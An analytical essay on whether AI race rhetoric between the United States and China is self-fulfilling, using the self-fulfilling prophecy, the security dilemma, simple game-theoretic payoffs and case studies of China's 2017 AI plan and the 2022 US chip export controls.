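# Self-fulfilling race narratives and the security dilemma in AI

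## How a belief in a race can bring one about

A race narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) describes AI as a contest between states, which one side will win and the other will lose. Such narratives spread quickly after 2017, when Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the American security think tank CNAS, described Putin's view as commonplace in the world's capitals. The main contestants in these narratives are the United States and China. In the strongest versions, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

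Critics of the race narrative argue that when officials and companies describe AI as a race, rivals may see the words and the policies that follow as threats, and start to race in response. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were early to raise this worry, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the narrative and an actual race as separate hazards, and feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict between states would become more likely. They also wrote that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and governments announced national ambitions. This makes the causal claim harder to test, because the talk of a race and the competition grew together. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the claim more pointedly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that China does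 not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

Two older ideas explain how this could happen. Sociology supplies the self-fulfilling prophecy, and the study of international relations supplies the security dilemma.

### The bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) introduced his idea with a parable. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although the factories do not usually pay wages until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the growing queue makes the rumour true, and the bank fails within two days.

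The depositors in the queue are acting reasonably. Biggs (2011) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses little, while one who leaves them in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better evidence adds to the risk.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false when first held, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton added that whoever made the prediction will later cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Most of his essay concerns racial discrimination in America, but he also mentions two nations whose representatives believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. The claim about AI is nearly the same, except that people expect a race instead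 of a war.

Biggs tightened the definition by requiring that events would have turned out differently if the believer had believed something else. This test avoids the question of what the other party was really like beforehand, which may have no answer. If police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, there is little point in asking whether the crowd was peaceable by nature, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home had the police held off. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether Beijing was really racing before Washington said so, but whether Beijing would have acted differently had Washington believed something else is at least a question of fact. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved mistake the cause and think their belief merely described the existing situation.

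Biggs qualifies the parable with later research by economic historians. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a while, as seems to have happened in the panic of 1893. But studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Biggs places Merton's story, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often sank solvent banks. A prophecy that comes true may have caused the outcome or merely predicted it, and people living through the events can't tell which.

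### Arming for safety

The leaders of a rival state, unlike a bank, hear what others say about them and choose a response. The political scientist John Herz gave their predicament its name in 1950. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, whatever the first intended. ("State" is shorthand here for the officials who decide on its behalf.)

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) became the standard account of the security dilemma. Within a country, people can protect themselves by barring their windows and avoiding dark streets, which threatens no one but criminals. Between states, no higher authority enforces promises, and the measures one state takes to protect itself often threaten others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and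 isolate colonies. It therefore threatened every country that had any of these, whatever the British wanted.

The dilemma is worse when leaders do not know they are in it. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming to feel threatened by the treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Jervis quotes the exchange as an example of this error. An official who assumes everyone knows his country is peaceful will treat a rival's alarm as an admission of hostile intent and its new weapons as proof of it.

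Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two variables, which combine to give four possible worlds. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. The second is whether observers can distinguish weapons and policies that protect a state from those that let it attack.

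| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of his four cases, in which attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Decision-makers believed that attack had a great advantage, so they armed in haste and, once war seemed likely, hurried to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave defence the advantage, but by the time the war showed this, decision-makers had already acted on their mistaken belief.

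Researchers disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that AI might help an attacker design new biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power would be out of reach even with AGI, because nobody could rehearse it in real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from outside networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends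 on what decision-makers believe about the technology, which is essentially the lesson of 1914. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore provoke a preventive attack even if the strike itself were technically impossible.

AI may give an advantage to whoever moves first. If AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, a small lead might become decisive before anyone could catch up. Jervis observed that states expecting short, decisive wars cannot safely wait for unambiguous evidence that a rival is arming. Leaders who expect a short, decisive race are in the same position. Some analysts reply that espionage would soon erase any lead, leaving less reason to hurry.

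With AI, it is hard to tell attack from defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps and colleagues volume that civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so inspectors checking for military uses would also need access to a country's economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry distinguishing marks or run on distinct hardware, which is in effect a plan to move AI down a row in the table. AI capability is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that observers can count planes and missiles but have no such unit for AI.

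The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's point that AI capability is easy to fake. The article also recalls a case in which experts misjudged a rival's weapons even though spies could count them. In the late 1950s, leading American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for a sprint to close the gap. A 1961 American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. The false belief drove an American build-up, but it was self-fulfilling only if Soviet leaders then built missiles they would not otherwise have built, and the 1961 figures don't show whether they did.

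AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, and the dispute is over which column it belongs in. Being in the upper row means that leaders' statements matter more than they would in a contest over, say, border forts. When a state's equipment reveals little about its aims, its rivals must judge those aims by other evidence, such as its leaders' public speeches.

### Two models of a rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how hostility between states grows. In the spiral model, states that want only security become enemies because each misreads the other's defensive steps. In the deterrence model, the rival really is expansionist, and restraint invites it to press its advantage. An expansionist state would exploit another's restraint even if it felt safe, whereas a security-seeking state would not.

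The models lead to opposite policies because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival wants. If the rival is frightened, a new weapons programme creates the enemy it was meant to guard against, and the sensible course is reassurance, which means acting to persuade the rival that one is security-seeking. An expansionist rival will see reassurance as weakness, so it is better to arm early and stand firm. Either policy does damage when leaders apply it to the wrong sort of state. Jervis suggests that France's excessive firmness towards Germany in the 1920s may have caused needless hostility. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Its leaders had concluded that better diplomacy could have averted the First World War, so they were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy, which was well designed for a Germany that wanted only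 security, "helped destroy Europe".

The same evidence can fit both models. A state that arms beyond its apparent needs may be planning an attack, but Jervis warns that it may instead be an insecure state that would cut back if conciliated and reply in kind if confronted. Charles Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, since competition can grow between states that seek only security and judge their situation sensibly.

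### A game with numbers

A simple game makes the disagreement precise. Two states each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone but races if it doubts the other will hold back. Jervis uses an older name, the stag hunt, for a game with the same order of preferences. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

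Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race. If the rival reasons the same way, both will race, although each would prefer that neither did.

If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint for any value of *p*. The margin is two points if the rival is sure to race and one if it is sure to hold back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to both racing. Beliefs about the rival no longer affect the choice, so trying to change them makes no difference. Jervis noted that cooperation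 is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma when the same players meet indefinitely, because each can punish the other later. That would not help in a race whose winner takes everything, because there would be no second round.

The confidence a state needs before it holds back rises steadily between the two games, reaching 80% when the payoff from racing alone is 3.5 and 100% when it is 4. The choice therefore depends heavily on what a lone winner would gain. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon titled their 2025 RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which is apt if the first state to build AGI gains a decisive advantage and can keep it. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the study on this issue, give a reason to lower the estimate of that gain. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the state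 that races hardest is also the most likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case it has won nothing. Two people who agree completely about China's intentions can still disagree about which game this is if only one of them takes that danger seriously.

The games also correspond to the spiral and deterrence models. A security-seeking state has the payoffs with the 3, and an expansionist state has those with the 5 because it would rather exploit a rival's restraint than share in it. The spiral model describes two security-seeking states that have lost confidence in each other, while the deterrence model describes a rival that would not hold back even if it were confident the other side would.

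### What words do to the odds

Suppose a state is 80% sure its rival is security-seeking. If, for simplicity, security-seeking states hold back and expansionist ones race, the state is also 80% sure its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the state holds back.

The rival's leader then announces a bid for dominance in AI. A security-seeking leader might do this to please voters or win funding from a legislature. Suppose the probability of such an announcement is 0.4 for a security-seeking leader and 0.9 for an expansionist one. If 80 of every 100 possible rivals are security-seeking, 32 of those 80 would make the announcement, as would 18 of the 20 expansionists. Security-seekers therefore make up 32 of the 50 who announce, so the state's confidence that its rival is security-seeking drops from 80% to 64%, below the two-thirds threshold. Racing is now worth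 2.64 and holding back 2.56, so the state races.

The margin is thin, and the announcement matters only under certain conditions. If both kinds of state would make it equally often, the state remains 80% confident that its rival is security-seeking. Statements that either kind could make without giving anything up are called cheap talk, and a sceptic will say that speeches about winning at AI are mostly that. To push this state over its threshold, the announcement must be at least twice as likely to come from an expansionist rival as from a security-seeking one. For a state that began 95% confident, it would have to be nearly ten times as likely. On this reckoning, rhetoric can tip a state that is already near its threshold but does little to one that is far from it on either side. Silence is also evidence, and a rival that had the chance to make the bid but did not would raise confidence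 to 96%. Deeds that an expansionist state would be less willing to perform, known as costly signals, are generally better evidence than silence.

Rhetoric can also change how leaders value the possible outcomes. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who come to believe that falling behind means ruin might value holding back alone at −2 instead of 0. They would then need to be 80% confident, rather than 67%, that their rival will hold back before doing so themselves, even though they have learned nothing new about that rival. Jervis held that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

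The simplification leaves out that security-seeking states also race when they doubt the other side, which is what makes a belief in a race self-fulfilling. A state that is 80% sure of its rival's good intentions will still race if it sees more than one chance in six that a well-meaning rival will race out of fear. Jervis described this regress among the hunters in a stag hunt. A hunter who says he suspects the others will desert makes them fear that he will. They then become more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to desert too.

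Suppose the leader who announced the bid for dominance was security-seeking all along. The listener races in response, and the speaker, who assumes that only expansionists race, decides that the listener must be one and begins to race in earnest. Each state ends up with a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4. The speaker can now cite the listener's programme as proof that there was a race from the beginning, as Merton said the prophet would.

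### Four routes, and what would count as evidence

In that example the rival sees a threat, but race talk could also constrain the speaker's own side. A politician who has told the public for years that the country must win will find it politically damaging to propose a pause, even once persuaded that the rival would reciprocate. This is rhetorical entrapment, in which a policymaker's public arguments make it politically damaging to adopt a policy that contradicts them.

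A frame can also shape how officials interpret a situation, including which options they think they have. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and on balance favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A frame can also spread between countries. When American analysts argued in the 1970s over whether having more nuclear missiles than a rival brought political advantage, Jervis answered that it would if people believed it did, and that America's allies and neutral countries took their beliefs largely from the American debate.

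Finally, race talk closes off cooperation. Wary states can still hold back together if they can check on each other. Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side sees the other keep its word before much is at stake. Such arrangements need regular meetings, shared information and officials willing to defend both at home. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase secrecy and make joint safety research much harder, which would remove the means by which states might regain confidence in each other.

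All of this establishes that rhetoric could make a difference, but not that it did. Medical researchers can measure the effect of belief by giving some patients a placebo, but nobody can run that experiment on governments, so the evidence has to come from the historical record. Under Biggs's counterfactual, the rival's conduct should change after the rhetoric, in a direction it was not already taking. Its officials should also cite the rhetoric as a reason, preferably in documents they did not write for foreign readers, since a government that meant to race anyway would welcome a public excuse. A build-up that began before the rhetoric, grew in line with the country's resources and continued regardless of tone would be evidence against the claim that rhetoric mattered, and for the view that states race whatever anyone says.

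The effects of race rhetoric are hard to separate from those of policy, because the rhetoric tends to accompany export controls, subsidies and military contracts. A rival may respond to an export control exactly as it would have if officials had announced it in neutral technical language, in which case the policy, not the rhetoric, caused the response. The most informative episodes are those in which a government changed its rhetoric but not its policy, or the reverse.

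Another of Merton's tests is to see what happens when people drop the belief. White trade unionists in America had excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. In industries where the unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking all but disappeared, which showed that the exclusion had caused it. The equivalent for AI would be a rival easing off after a period of milder language, with policy otherwise unchanged. But some predictions change people's conduct in ways that prevent the predicted outcome, and Merton called these suicidal prophecies. Two governments alarmed by the same forecast of a race might open talks to prevent it, so the absence of a race would not prove that talk of one had been harmless, or even that it had had no effect.

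## China's 2017 AI plan and how Washington read it

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, with targets through 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race narrative, traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, came out within two weeks, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished it under the heading "In Their Own Words".

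### What the drafters wrote

The drafters set goals for three dates.

| | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020** | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| **2025** | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| **2030** | World-leading theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

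A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Jeffrey Ding calculated in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet even the first target.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It said that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their national security, and that China should seize the initiative and build a first-mover advantage. It never named the United States or described the competition as a race. It also acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in areas from basic theory to high-end chips and a severe shortage of leading researchers.

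One of the plan's six main tasks was to integrate military and civilian work on AI. The plan called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian advances to pass quickly into military use. It also called for AI in policing and surveillance, including systems that would detect shifts in the public's mood early enough for officials to act.

The plan was just as explicit about cooperation. It invited foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, proposed joint centres abroad and jointly written technical standards, and promised that China would participate actively in the global governance of AI. It also called for the beginnings of AI laws, ethical norms and a safety assessment system by 2025. Some of this cooperation would also help China catch up, since the plan encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and recruit foreign scientists.

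### What they were reacting to

The best-supported foreign influence is other governments' AI strategies, because the drafters mentioned that developed countries were issuing them. Kania (2017) noted in *Battlefield Singularity* that the Obama administration had published three reports on AI in 2016, one of them a research strategy. Ding found that Chinese experts and decision-makers knew the American, European and Japanese strategies well. But the American reports cannot have started Chinese planning, because Beijing issued an "Internet+" plan for AI in May 2016, before any of them appeared.

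The evidence that AlphaGo helped prompt the plan is more circumstantial. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, at least ten years sooner than experts had expected. Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's translators, wrote in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that Lee's defeat appeared to have helped bring about the plan, and that people had called the defeat China's "Sputnik moment". Her account is plausible and fits the timing, but the plan's drafters did not mention the match.

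There is less evidence that American military strategy influenced the plan. In 2014 the Pentagon had launched its Third Offset Strategy, an effort to keep American forces ahead through new technology, including AI and autonomous systems. This would have given Chinese planners a reason to worry, but the closest the drafters came to mentioning it was a remark that China's position in national security and international competition had become "more complex".

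Domestic motives are easier to document. The drafters wrote at length about slowing growth, an ageing population and pressure on the environment. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by the plan's translators (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), also attributes the plan partly to a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would restore it. Kania thought that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, China's largest internet companies, might have helped draft the plan.

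The plan was therefore partly a response to the United States, as the security dilemma would predict. The evidence suggests that Chinese officials reacted to what Americans had built and planned, as seen in the Go match and the research strategy. There is little sign that they reacted to American rhetoric about winning a race.

### From "major" to "dominant"

The plan's most quoted goal is hard to translate. DigiChina translated it as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, while China Daily, a state newspaper, had told its English readers that China should be "one of the major" centres. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show whether there is one such centre or several. China Daily's version suited a government that wanted to sound modest abroad. The plan's ambition doesn't depend on this adjective, though,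 because the drafters also wanted China to reach "world-leading levels" and occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

Other writers went further than either translation. Kania wrote "premier" in The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), and the European Chamber, which lobbies for European business in China, used "dominant global player" in its note *China's AI Ambitions*. The South China Morning Post ran the headline *World dominance in three steps*. In DigiChina's translation, the drafters described only the market as dominant, and they wanted it to take the leading role in allocating resources.

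The claim that China aimed to surpass the United States developed in a similar way. Kania's 2017 article said that China would advance its AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". This was her own cautious inference. Brown's later student article, *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, presented this possibility as the State Council's stated goal. It said that the plan "clearly states" a goal of surpassing the United States, and cited the translators' commentary.

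U.S. government bodies used the stronger language from the start. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in its 2017 annual report of a "whole-of-government plan to achieve dominance in advanced technology". The phrase referred to Chinese policy on several technologies, including AI. Contractors soon did the same. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race and suggested the contest might matter more.

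### The commission's version

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence legislation for 2019, and asked it to consider, among other things, how the United States could keep its technological advantage. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its vice chair was Robert Work, who had been the leading advocate of the Third Offset Strategy as deputy defence secretary. The other members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the commission's interim report.

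NSCAI discussed the 2017 plan most directly in its *Draft Final Report* (2021), which cites DigiChina's translation in a footnote. The commission wrote that China had set goals, timelines and resources "to lead the world in AI by 2030", which is a fair summary. The next sentence describes "a centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract foreign knowledge through espionage, recruitment, technology transfer and investment. The State Council's plan includes recruitment and investment but not espionage. The commission had other grounds for the charge, and Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, agreed that China had sometimes stolen foreign know-how. But someone who had not read the State Council's plan could easily conclude that it called for theft.

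By its *Final Report* in March 2021, NSCAI was describing a contest between two countries. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned of China's "ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader". The executive summary described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest". "Surpass" is a reasonable inference, since a country that means to lead the world must overtake whoever is ahead. "Win" is harder to justify because it implies a finish line and a loser, while the 2017 plan mainly set targets for the quality of Chinese research and the size of Chinese industry.

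The commission also wrote in its draft that AlphaGo's victory had "shocked other nations into action", so its members evidently knew that foreign governments were responding to Western progress. But they did not ask whether China's plan might be partly defensive, and instead complained that the United States had not reacted in the same way. Dean Acheson made a similar error over NATO in 1949.

NSCAI's recommendations were more mixed than its slogans. It wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. But *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its final report, acknowledged that most indexes still put the United States ahead. The commission also opposed cutting all technological ties and proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology.

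### A plan for provincial officials

The State Council addressed the plan's cover notice to the governments of China's provinces, regions and largest cities, and to its own ministries, asking them to "please carefully implement" the plan. In China, such documents set a direction, and ministries and local governments then write their own plans and find their own money. The industry ministry soon produced a three-year programme, which DigiChina translated in January 2018, with specific measures of progress. The European Chamber observed that State Council papers have a record of quickly mobilising local governments and private companies. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government study, found that talk of leading the world encouraged Chinese businesses and citizens to adopt AI.

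A provincial official with money for either an AI park or a new road needs to believe, before choosing the park, that the leadership cares about AI, that delay would be harmful and that someone will check the results. The 2017 plan therefore linked AI to national security, warned that other countries were moving fast, gave dates and sums, and arranged for annual assessments. Foreign analysts look for the same things when they judge whether a government has hostile ambitions, so readers in Washington can take language meant to direct provincial spending as a challenge.

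The plan also had to satisfy the officials who negotiated it. Creemers compared it to a letter to Santa Claus, a long list of wishes with little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Foreign readers cannot easily tell these phrases from the ones officials intended to act on.

This makes the plan weak evidence about what kind of state China is. A Chinese government that wanted only prosperity and a secure defence would probably have published much the same document, and one that hoped to push the United States out of Asia might have too. The military chapter does little to distinguish between them, because either government would want its army to have the technology.

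The plan could still be good evidence of China's ambition, even if it was weak evidence of hostility. Creemers himself warned against dismissing it as paperwork, since officials had committed political capital to it and would spend a great deal of money on it. The translators disagreed about how much it would matter. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to do more than government planners, whereas Kania saw a detailed agenda with substantial funding. Two years later, DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reported that Chinese officials and companies had made remarkable efforts since 2017, although the plan's drafters might concede that their targets had been educated guesses.

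American officials were right that China wanted to lead in AI and that its army would benefit. But they wrongly treated a broad programme of economic development as mainly a campaign against the United States, and a list of hopes as a strategy already under way. Gregory Allen's February 2019 report for CNAS supported both parts of this judgement. He concluded that President Xi Jinping and other leaders did regard AI as critical to future military and economic power, but that most American commentary on Chinese AI was far from the facts.

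The commission also had a domestic purpose. Schmidt and Work wrote that they had "a duty to convince the leaders in the U.S. government" to pay for AI, and citing a foreign rival is a persuasive way to argue for spending. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal would get it done. The commissioners used the Chinese plan to press their government to act, much as the plan's drafters had used developed countries' strategies.

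Milder wording in Beijing probably would not have changed the commission's mind. In the chapter on competition and cooperation, the commissioners listed China's advances in commercial AI and wrote that none would be a security concern if China did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime" hostile to American interests. They had formed their view of the Chinese state on other grounds, including its surveillance of the Uyghur minority, before they considered the plan. The State Council gave them a date, 2030, and ambitions they could quote, which made an existing fear easier to explain to Congress.

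## The 2022 chip export controls and Beijing's response

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt had founded after his commission on AI closed. The commission had wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, but Sullivan called for a larger lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and that this no longer suited current conditions. For the most basic technologies, including processors and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

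Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. The commission had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the new rules to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission.

### What the controls covered

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security called the rules "targeted updates" in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or computers containing them, and to supply a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered some chips made outside the United States, which mattered because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the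 processors that Nvidia designs.

The rules also restricted the equipment and help that chip plants in China could get. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any plant in China that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are newer), or comparably advanced memory. Officials would refuse the licence by default if the plant was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if a multinational owned it. Americans also needed permission to help such plants develop or produce chips.

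The controls were legally a licensing system, but the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) that they amounted to an "effective embargo" on the technology used to make certain advanced chips and supercomputers.

The bureau gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an official quoted in the announcement, added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", the target set in the State Council's 2017 plan. She linked that ambition to surveillance and military modernisation.

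### How a military control could look like containment

The bureau defined the controls by chip type and country, so a Chinese hospital that wanted to train a model on X-rays needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory. It did this because civilian and military AI run on the same chips, and a rule that covered only the army would have been easy to evade through a civilian buyer. But this also meant that a control with a purely military purpose would have looked much like one meant to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Chinese officials who wanted to know which it was had to look for evidence of Washington's aims, which Sullivan had just stated.

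A numerical example illustrates his change of aim. Suppose the best chips improve by one generation every two years, and the United States withholds chips less than two generations old. A rival that is two generations behind in 2022 will still be two behind in 2028, because the chips it can buy improve along with the best ones. If the limit stays fixed at its 2022 level, the rival will be five generations behind by 2028 unless it learns to make better chips itself. The October rules set fixed limits, so a Chinese planner who had read the speech would conclude that the widening gap was intended.

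The next part of the speech was worse from Beijing's point of view. Sullivan praised the sanctions on Russia, saying they had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment and had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. He did not name China in this passage, and he did not use the word "race" at all. But he then described a competitor with nearly limitless resources that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership," and most listeners probably understood that he meant China.

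American officials and lawyers themselves connected the speech to the controls. A week before the controls came out, the White House official Tarun Chhabra said at the think tank Brookings that Sullivan had set out "our overall approach to technology competition" (Brookings transcript, 2022). Covington, another law firm, wrote in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) that the rules reflected a "new approach to technology containment", which Sullivan's speech had previewed. These lawyers were advising companies on compliance and had no reason to make Washington look aggressive. If they saw the policy as containment, Chinese officials could reasonably see it that way too.

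### Beijing's response

The Chinese government responded over three years, and the steps differ in how far they departed from what it was already doing.

| Date | Step | New, accelerated or already planned? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Foreign Ministry accuses Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony | An old complaint with a new target |
| December 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | New |
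| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips | New, under existing cybersecurity rules |
| July 2023 | Exporters need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | New |
| December 2023 | Purchasing guidelines steer government offices towards Chinese processors | Already planned, possibly accelerated |
| May 2024 | Third state chip fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Already planned, but on a larger scale |
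| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New, and an escalation of the 2023 licences |
| October 2025 | Broad licensing of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics | New in scope |

The chip fund is the weakest evidence that the controls changed China's course. Beijing had launched the first fund in 2014 and the second in 2019, so a third in 2024 kept to the same five-year interval. Its size, about that of the first two combined, may reflect the controls. It may equally reflect the rising cost of advanced plants or the CHIPS Act of August 2022, in which Congress committed $52 billion to American chipmaking. The purchasing guidelines also continued an earlier effort, since officials had been trying for years to get foreign computers out of government offices.

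The mineral controls are different. China had long dominated the supply of gallium and germanium without requiring a special licence to export them. It introduced that requirement nine months after the American rules, when Japan and the Netherlands were adopting their own chip controls under American pressure. The December 2024 ban came one day after Washington tightened its chip controls again. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry even borrowed from the American rules, saying it would examine case by case any export of rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these controls a month later, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce.

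Under Biggs's counterfactual test, the mineral controls are the Chinese response most plausibly caused by American action. But retaliating is different from racing, since a government might restrict gallium to punish the other side's policy or force its reversal even if it had no particular plans for AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's "escalatory response" as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly including over Taiwan. This is mutually escalating hostility, but showing a self-fulfilling race in AI would also require evidence that Beijing put more into AI and chips than it otherwise would have, and the evidence for that is the ambiguous chip fund.

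### Was it the policy or the words?

Xi Jinping gave the clearest sign of how China's leaders saw American policy. In March 2023 he told business representatives at an annual political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Because he was speaking to a domestic audience, the remark is better evidence of their views than a press statement for foreigners. He was also describing Western governments' actions rather than their rhetoric.

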